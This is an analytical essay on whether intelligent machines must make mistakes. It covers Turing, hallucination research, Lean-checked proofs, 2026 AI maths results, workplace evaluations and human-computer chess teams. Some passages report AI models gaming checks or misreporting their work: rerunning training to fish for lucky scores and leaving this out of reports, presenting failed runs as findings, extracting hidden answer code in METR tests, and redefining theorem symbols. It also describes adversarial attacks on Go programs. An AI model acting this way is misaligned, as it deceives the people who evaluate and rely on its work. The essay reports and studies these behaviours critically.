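A mind that always chose what had worked best so far would never discover anything better. Suppose a commuter's usual road takes 30 minutes. She notices a side road that she thinks has a one in four chance of taking 20 minutes and otherwise takes 35. Its expected time is 31.25 minutes, so for a single journey she should take her usual road. But if she has a hundred journeys ahead of her, she loses 5 minutes by trying the side road once if it is slow, and saves 1,000 minutes in total if it is fast. On average she gains about 246 minutes, so she should try it, even though it will probably be the wrong road that morning.

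The learning machine that Turing sketched in 1951 would keep a record of its past choices and their outcomes, and look up similar situations before it chose again. A teacher would press one key for pleasure and another for pain. Turing also wanted to give the machine a tape of random digits to use in its choices, so that its experience would not completely determine its behaviour. The tape would also lead the machine to try new options, though Turing didn't present it as a way of doing that.

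Turing thought that a machine would reveal that it was a machine if it kept making the same mistake and nobody could correct it by argument. By that standard, a machine shows intelligence by learning from its mistakes rather than by making them.

Learning requires less error than it seems to. The commuter knew that the side road would probably be slower, so she drew no false conclusion when she tried it. She accepted a likely delay to find out how long the road took. A machine can often experiment in training, where mistakes do no harm. Braun's chess network made its worst blunders in training games against itself. Training of this kind is less useful where no simulation is accurate enough, as with a new drug, because somebody then has to take the risk of the trials.

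### Why a machine need not err as people do

Together, these reasons show that a machine that commits itself on hard questions will sometimes be wrong, but not that it has to be wrong as often as people are. In the bakery, the best forecast from two Saturdays has an avoidable error of 75 in addition to the noise. A machine with records of a hundred Saturdays can reduce that to 4, but the total falls only from 475 to 404, and the baker might hardly notice. Even a much better forecaster looks only slightly better when the outcome is mostly luck. The same improvement would be obvious on a task with little noise.

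A machine also doesn't need to make the same kinds of mistakes as people, who misremember, lose concentration and forget to carry digits when adding. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck is said to have once given 57 as an example of a prime number, and a calculator that corrected him would not have made him less inventive. In a machine, it is easy to connect a heuristic that suggests ideas to a program that does the arithmetic reliably.

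Some machines make mistakes on purpose to seem human. Turing's best-known paper describes a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. In its sample conversation, the questioner asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing's Error* argues that Turing probably made the mistake deliberately, since he expected a machine to introduce errors so that its accuracy in arithmetic wouldn't give it away. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed such a test by posing as a 13-year-old who spoke English as a second language, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its errors. Errors like these only help a machine pass as human, and it would be no less intelligent without them.

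### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models offer a better test of whether machines have to make errors, because they state falsehoods even though their makers want them to be accurate. Engineers call a plausible, confident falsehood a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

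They trace hallucinations partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. They prove that a well-trained model will produce some errors at this stage even if every sentence in the collection is true. The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can write can also judge, because we can count a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model judges badly, it must also write badly:

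error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − two corrections

One correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small for a fact like a birthday, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The other correction measures how far the model's probabilities differ from its training text, and pretraining tends to make that small too.

A model can judge spelling well because spelling has patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Turing invented and Good published in 1953. It estimates how much a sample has missed from the share of the sample that appears exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

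Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers usually judge models by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting 9 points for a wrong answer. If the model's confidence is *c*, its expected score for answering is then *c* − 9(1 − *c*), which is positive only if *c* is above 0.9.

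In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argued again that grading models on accuracy encourages hallucinations, and noted that these persisted in the best models despite search tools and other remedies. It is hard to say how much a change in grading would help. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the *Nature* paper names both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but doesn't separate the two with data.

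Better methods remove some errors. Asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a system with a calculator and a database of answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. But few people would call that system intelligent, because it could never produce anything new. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a result closer to Turing's claim about new methods. They say that a model innovates if it has any chance of producing a statement absent from its training data. They assume that at most *K* statements are true, and that nothing in the data indicates which of the *U* unseen statements are among them. Each unseen statement then has a chance of at most *K*/*U* of being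 true. If *K* is a thousand and *U* is a million, anything new that the model produces is false at least 99.9% of the time, so a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate.

Das and Srivastava also trained very simple language models on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model wrote a sentence that wasn't in its training data, the more often human and AI judges said its output couldn't be a review. Das and Srivastava accept that today's large models may behave differently.

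The result depends heavily on the assumption that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has learned to add should assign a higher probability to "3,517 + 2 = 3,519" than to "3,517 + 2 = 3,520", even if it has seen neither. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could also reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. In some fields, a computer can provide that feedback with near-perfect accuracy.

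### A fallible generator and a strict checker

Turing's trade-off between originality and reliability applies to a mind that has to be both original and reliable in a single step. An engineer can divide the work between a generator, which proposes answers, and a checker, which rejects the bad ones. The generator can then be wrong nearly all the time. If only 1% of its attempts are correct, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one correct answer. A perfect checker rejects all the wrong ones, so the mistakes use computing time but don't reach the system's users.

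But the checker has to be very strict. Suppose it passes every correct attempt and also 1% of the wrong ones. If 100 out of 10,000 attempts are correct, it will pass those 100 and 99 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts will be wrong.

A system that generates possible answers and checks them still needs a good generator, because most of its intelligence is in guessing where to look. Turing imagined a machine that makes every possible statement sooner or later, and called its verdicts worthless because it would state falsehoods about as often as truths. A checker could in principle reject the falsehoods. But with 50 symbols there are about 10^1,699 different texts of 1,000 characters, too many for any computer to work through to find a short proof.

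Mathematics suits this approach because computers can check proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use a program called Lean for this. Lean needs every step, including those that proofs written for people skip because any expert can fill them in, so translating a proof into a formal one used to take years. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to 500,000 lines.

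In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a much larger project, the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which it describes in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. All finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which consist of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference from earlier work, because AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary. According to Hales, people later cut another AI-written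 proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

The work exposed many errors in the published proofs. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that the list is complete. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion the 1986 proof relied on. The theorem is still true, and Axiom gave a new proof.

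So the human proof had a gap at an important point for forty years, although the result was right. Fermat may have been in a similar position. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that mathematicians now believe his "marvelous proof" of his last theorem was wrong. These cases fit Turing's view that mathematicians' instincts can lead them to a truth before they have a sound argument for it. The Axiom project is also evidence that a machine can become more accurate without becoming less inventive, because its result includes a new proof of an important theorem and is more accurate than the human work it replaced.

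A strict checker removes errors only from what it checks. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it will have a valid proof. The DeepMind agents that redefined the symbols in their theorems exploited this weakness.

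Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. In the Axiom project, only about 5,600 of the 43.1 million lines contain definitions that affect the theorem's meaning, so a reader who trusts Lean can skip the rest. Readers also have to check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper. In autumn 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, including 290 results with Lean code. Xena found that for about 38 of these results, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

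A written argument can also still contain mistakes after it has been turned into a formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system may change an argument while translating it, since the goal is to produce something that Lean accepts. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written one. A student learning from the written proof therefore can't rely on Lean having accepted the formal one.

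Most intellectual work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Software tests can miss faults, and no program can certify that a diagnosis, a history book or a business plan is right. In those fields, a machine must either risk being wrong or say less, as people do, and its errors will reach users unless a person or another machine catches them.

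## What current AI systems do better and worse than people

By the end of 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, in a field where a computer can check every step. The same systems could not do a research group's routine work to the standard the group expects of its staff. Together, these results are evidence against both the view that machines are only faster than people and the view that they are already superior in general.

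### Open problems that fast calculation had not solved

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that a function called the zeta function equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is never far out. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million. By 2004 a program had checked the first ten trillion zeros and found them all on the line. But there are infinitely many zeros, so no program could check them all, however fast it was.

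On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean and a second, independently written checker both accepted it. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

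According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), some of the ideas in the proof come from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov counted points by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there can be at most ten points.

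Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge was trying to combine two different ideas from a toy problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where the same tricks might apply. This led to chains of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and each lift imitates a repeat. Claude suggested that a sum of length *X* needs a chain of √*X* lifts, an idea Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He counted tens of such contributions and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

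The November proof doesn't look like the result of running an earlier attempt for longer, though the comparison is rough. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the November proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so the successful attempt could build on ideas that the earlier one lacked. It may also have had a better model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) suspects that Alpöge's success reflects both skill with AI and better models with more computing power, but doesn't know how much each contributed.

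OpenAI's October results included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. Mathematicians had long expected any proof to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), this one needed none and relied instead on hidden connections between existing ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". A machine that has read nearly everything has an advantage in finding such connections, and this advantage comes from memory at least as much as from speed.

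A defender of the speed-only view can reply that people would eventually have solved the problem themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written, without AI, a draft of a different proof that runs to more than 900 pages. Mowshowitz notes that, by Masullo's own account, the draft has a number of problems and is far from ready. If Masullo completes it, one person will have done in part of a career what Claude and Alpöge did in weeks, and the machine's advantage on this problem would look much more like speed.

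Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in optimisation. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in the field. One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, which means finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest mix of animal feeds that meets every nutritional requirement. The algorithm is "strongly polynomial", meaning that it is efficient and that its number of arithmetic steps doesn't grow when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short route along the edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. A fast search might find a counterexample to a conjecture by chance, but it is harder to explain the algorithm by speed, because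 it is a general method that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, and nobody had found one in decades of trying.

Famous successes can mislead, because nobody publishes a full list of the problems AI failed to solve, and models may be solving the ones that happen to suit them. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, replies that it was reasonable to suspect this of earlier results but not of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the sign to watch for.

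Some critics doubt that such results count as mathematical achievements. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, still leaves thirteen steps unproved. These are good reasons to think AI is much worse at explaining this proof than at finding it. But a poor explanation doesn't make the theorem less true, and few people would dismiss a human mathematician's work as mere fast calculation because it was badly written.

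### Where the same systems fall short at work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models could do the jobs of staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The models receive tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch has a list of items it would use to judge an employee, and the score is the percentage that the model's work satisfies. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

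In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's visual style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer given the same task drew a simple one. Hong and colleagues point out that work at the 65% level still fails, because someone has to find and fix every mistake.

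Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including two newer ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above human work that was better, so asking them to check their own work would not have fixed much.

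The finding that no model passed any task is a little less striking because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. A test that drops tasks once models can do them understates what models can do. The employee standard is also high. Two Claude models fell short of it but reached the level of a human contractor at analysing a data centre.

AI agents also do worse than professionals on most of the freelance projects they have been tested on. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

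### Finding research ideas and judging them

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a problem Epoch set for models that was harder than its test of office work. Each model had to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

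GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous count, or 15% after accounting for how much its technique slowed training. Much of what it did came from older methods. Fable 5 achieved almost nothing. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human paper also failed to match its result, which suggests that they were short of research skill as well as ideas.

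Owen and Bye chose a demanding comparison, because the human method had worked well enough to publish and most ideas that researchers try presumably do not. A typical researcher with the same computing budget might also have failed, but would hopefully have reported the result more honestly.

Models also seem to be poor judges of other people's research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match the experts on 55 or more pairs, as the best model did, about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These results suggest that the 60% may have been partly luck and that progress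 on other tasks had not carried over to this one, but 92 pairs are too few to show that the newer models had got worse.

Yet AI agents have outperformed experienced people at another kind of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault could be measured, so an agent could try a method, check whether the fault became rarer, and try again, without needing to be good at predicting which methods would work.

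### Moravec's paradox

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to give a computer an adult's ability at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals' senses and movement had improved through hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning is recent. We inherited a highly developed ability to walk across a cluttered room but no comparable ability for algebra, so we find algebra harder and a machine needs much less to overtake us at it.

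The paradox still holds in part, but driving, which uses much of that old machinery, is no longer a good example of something machines can't do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. Over 270 million miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California nonetheless barred them from freeways in November, because several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Most learner drivers would not make these mistakes. Driving also doesn't require a robot to use hands, so success on the road is weak evidence that robots could cook in an unfamiliar kitchen or lift a patient out of bed.

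Moravec's explanation fits Fable 5.1's cluttered chart if a designer's eye depends on visual abilities that evolved long ago. It fits the other office and research results much less well. Planning an experiment is as abstract as proving a theorem, and evolution prepared us for neither, but in 2026 machines were far better at proving theorems than at planning experiments.

### Tasks that are cheap to check

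Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and reliably. This matters because developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. The method works well for proofs and for code with tests, but badly for choosing a research direction, where judging the result may take years and depend on taste. After training, a system can also use easy checks to discard its own bad attempts, as it can with proofs by running the proof checker Lean.

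The two studies of safety research support this account better than a comparison between mathematics and graphic design could, because both are from the same field. Models did badly at judging which proposal was better, but did well when they could measure how often a fault occurred.

The models failed at Epoch's invention task even though they could measure their scores. Each measurement required a training run, so they could make relatively few, and chance affected the results enough for Fable 5 to look for scores that were good by luck. A slow, noisy score helps a learner much less than a proof checker does. Success seems to depend on how many reliable checks a system can get within its budget, and many subjects that people think of as measurable, such as medicine, would provide few.

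Machines also do well at some tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Nobody has a program that certifies a good translation or summary, yet language models are good at both because they can imitate a vast amount of competent human writing. To go far beyond the people it imitates, a machine needs some other training signal, and the most impressive results so far have come where that signal was easy to obtain.

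### A hole in superhuman Go

Even in subjects where answers can be checked, the best model at one task may not be the best at another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record for mathematics on Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 at programming. A model's abilities can be just as uneven within a single game.

Go programs passed the best human players in 2016 and 2017. Results in Go are very easy to check because the rules settle who has won, and a program can play millions of games against itself. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. Its main strategy was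 to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo treated these stones as safe until it was too late to save them.

People could learn the trick. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play. A human professional would have seen the danger to the ring many moves earlier.

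Tom Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences against these attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo trained on examples of the losing positions, put another program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and built a third with a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new opponent trained specifically to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

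The weakness probably survived because programs that learn from their own games seldom reach such positions and so get little practice at them. Easily checked results help a program only in the situations its training covers. The weakness matters little in ordinary games, since opponents will never stumble on the trick, and KataGo remained far better than people at normal Go. A similar weakness would matter a great deal in a job such as screening payments for fraud, where someone has a reason to look for it. The Go weakness is also an unusually clear case of the strange intelligence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect from machines.

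### Whether the gaps are closing

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon has about even odds of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours, however long the model itself takes.

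*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how quickly the figure has risen. In January the longest horizon was about five hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test and few of the remaining ones were long enough to be informative.

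Cheating makes the measurement even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In the original test, the length of task that the best models could do had doubled every four months. Models were weaker at work that needed judgment. They designed evaluations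 for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models' judgment therefore seems to be improving too, from a lower starting point and at a rate that is harder to measure.

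AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had more than one plausible interpretation. Because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the faster progress could at first widen the gap between how well AI does them and how well it does open-ended work.

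Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from such tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, as projected from benchmarks, is 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. If this length doubles every four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would be only some 20 months behind its performance on the tests. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and in that case performance on real work isn't following the same curve.

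The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction. That milestone is close to general superiority in intellectual work, and both dates are decades after machines began to solve famous problems in mathematics.

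Forecasters have recently expected progress in mathematics to be far slower than it was. According to Mowshowitz, in July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus still put the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement it put the proof around 2035. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that the proof would come around 2050. These errors may justify shortening forecasts for programming too, but the case is weaker for occupations in which nobody can quickly tell good work from bad. Williams thinks AI may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

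## Human-computer teams in chess

A machine that is much better than people at some tasks and worse at others could be a good partner for a person. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider made this case in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), when computers did little besides calculate. Chess later became the longest-running test of the idea.

### Licklider's division of labour

In 1957 Licklider tried to record how he spent his working hours. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also found that he often chose problems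 according to how much clerical work they involved. He studied only himself and admitted that he might not be typical.

Licklider wanted computers to take over the preparation. The person would set the goals, think of hypotheses, decide what counted as success and judge the results. The computer would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. The person would also deal with situations that no program covered. Each such situation is very unlikely, but Licklider pointed out that the chance of at least one occurring is often too high to ignore.

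Licklider did not expect this arrangement to last. He was willing to concede that machines would do most thinking by themselves in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That would give people about five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it, but Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He did not count it as a partnership when engineers set out to automate a whole system, fell short, and left the remaining jobs to people, who were there "more to help than to be helped".

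### Kasparov's Advanced Chess

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a PC with chess software and a database of a few million games. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess and hoped it would produce the best chess ever played.

Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls beating Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, then drawing 3–3 with him a month later when both players used computers. The software warned both players of tactical blunders, which cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculation. The games were still far from perfect, partly because the players had little time to consult their machines.

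Six games are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the computers helped Topalov more than Kasparov. The match didn't test whether either team was better than a computer by itself, because no computer played alone.

### The freestyle tournaments

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" chess tournaments. Entrants could use any help they liked, including computers, books and grandmasters, and some entered a computer that played by itself. Chess players call a human-computer team a "centaur".

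PAL was also developing Hydra, a chess supercomputer that many people expected to win the first event. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that a 16-processor Hydra playing without human help scored only 3.5 points out of 8. A 32-processor version with some human help scored 4, which its operators blamed on new software they had not fully tested. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. The only machine that got that far by itself lost to a grandmaster using a weaker machine.

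ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identifies the surprise winners as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated about 1,700 and 1,400, who used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and another strong player, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points higher than the winners. Without computers, a player that far behind should score about one point in 300 games.

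Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine but a worse process. Luck in one match does not explain the amateurs' result, since they had also finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier and the main event. ChessBase reports that Cramton later reached the final of the eighth tournament under another name. Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues compared people's results in ordinary tournaments with their results in freestyle chess, and found that the best tournament players were not the best at freestyle.

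But calling Stephen a "weak player" is misleading, because he had played more than 10,000 games with chess programs on the tournament's server. He and Cramton were mediocre chess players but experts at using chess engines. Kasparov's conclusion is better read as a claim about which skill mattered than as evidence that almost anyone with a good method could have won.

Machines with little or no human help soon did better. ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006) describes the winner of the second event as a team "driven by the program Hydra". ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing by itself came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth event.

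### What the human partners did

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of the work before the games. For the decisive game against Dobrov, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of games between engines. Their 16th move came from a correspondence game Stephen had found months earlier, and opening books listed the position as satisfactory for Black. They were still following their preparation and had used almost no time. Two moves later, neither they nor their programs could find a good move for Black.

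During play, they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what several engines recommended. Each man investigated different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They knew which kinds of position each program tended to misjudge, so they could decide which to trust when the evaluations differed. They could also overrule all the engines. At move 23, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but the two men moved their queen instead, because this forced Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square before he could advance his central pawns.

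The human players also directed the computer's search. A program that searches a limited number of moves ahead can miss a disaster or an opportunity just beyond that limit, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. A person can play a promising line forward on the screen and restart the search from there, so that the program examines later moves. This is close to what Licklider had in mind, since the person decides which questions to ask and the machine does the calculation.

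### Regan's comparison of teams and engines

Tournament results depend on who enters and on luck. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he used the chess program Stockfish 4 to judge games from all eight freestyle tournaments and from many events in which computers played alone. The full collection has 4,374 performances of at least 100 moves each, where a performance is usually one entrant's games in one event.

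Regan measured how often players chose the move that Stockfish ranked best, and how much worse their moves were than that move on average. A third measure adjusts the average error for how far ahead or behind the player was, because people make larger errors in lopsided positions.

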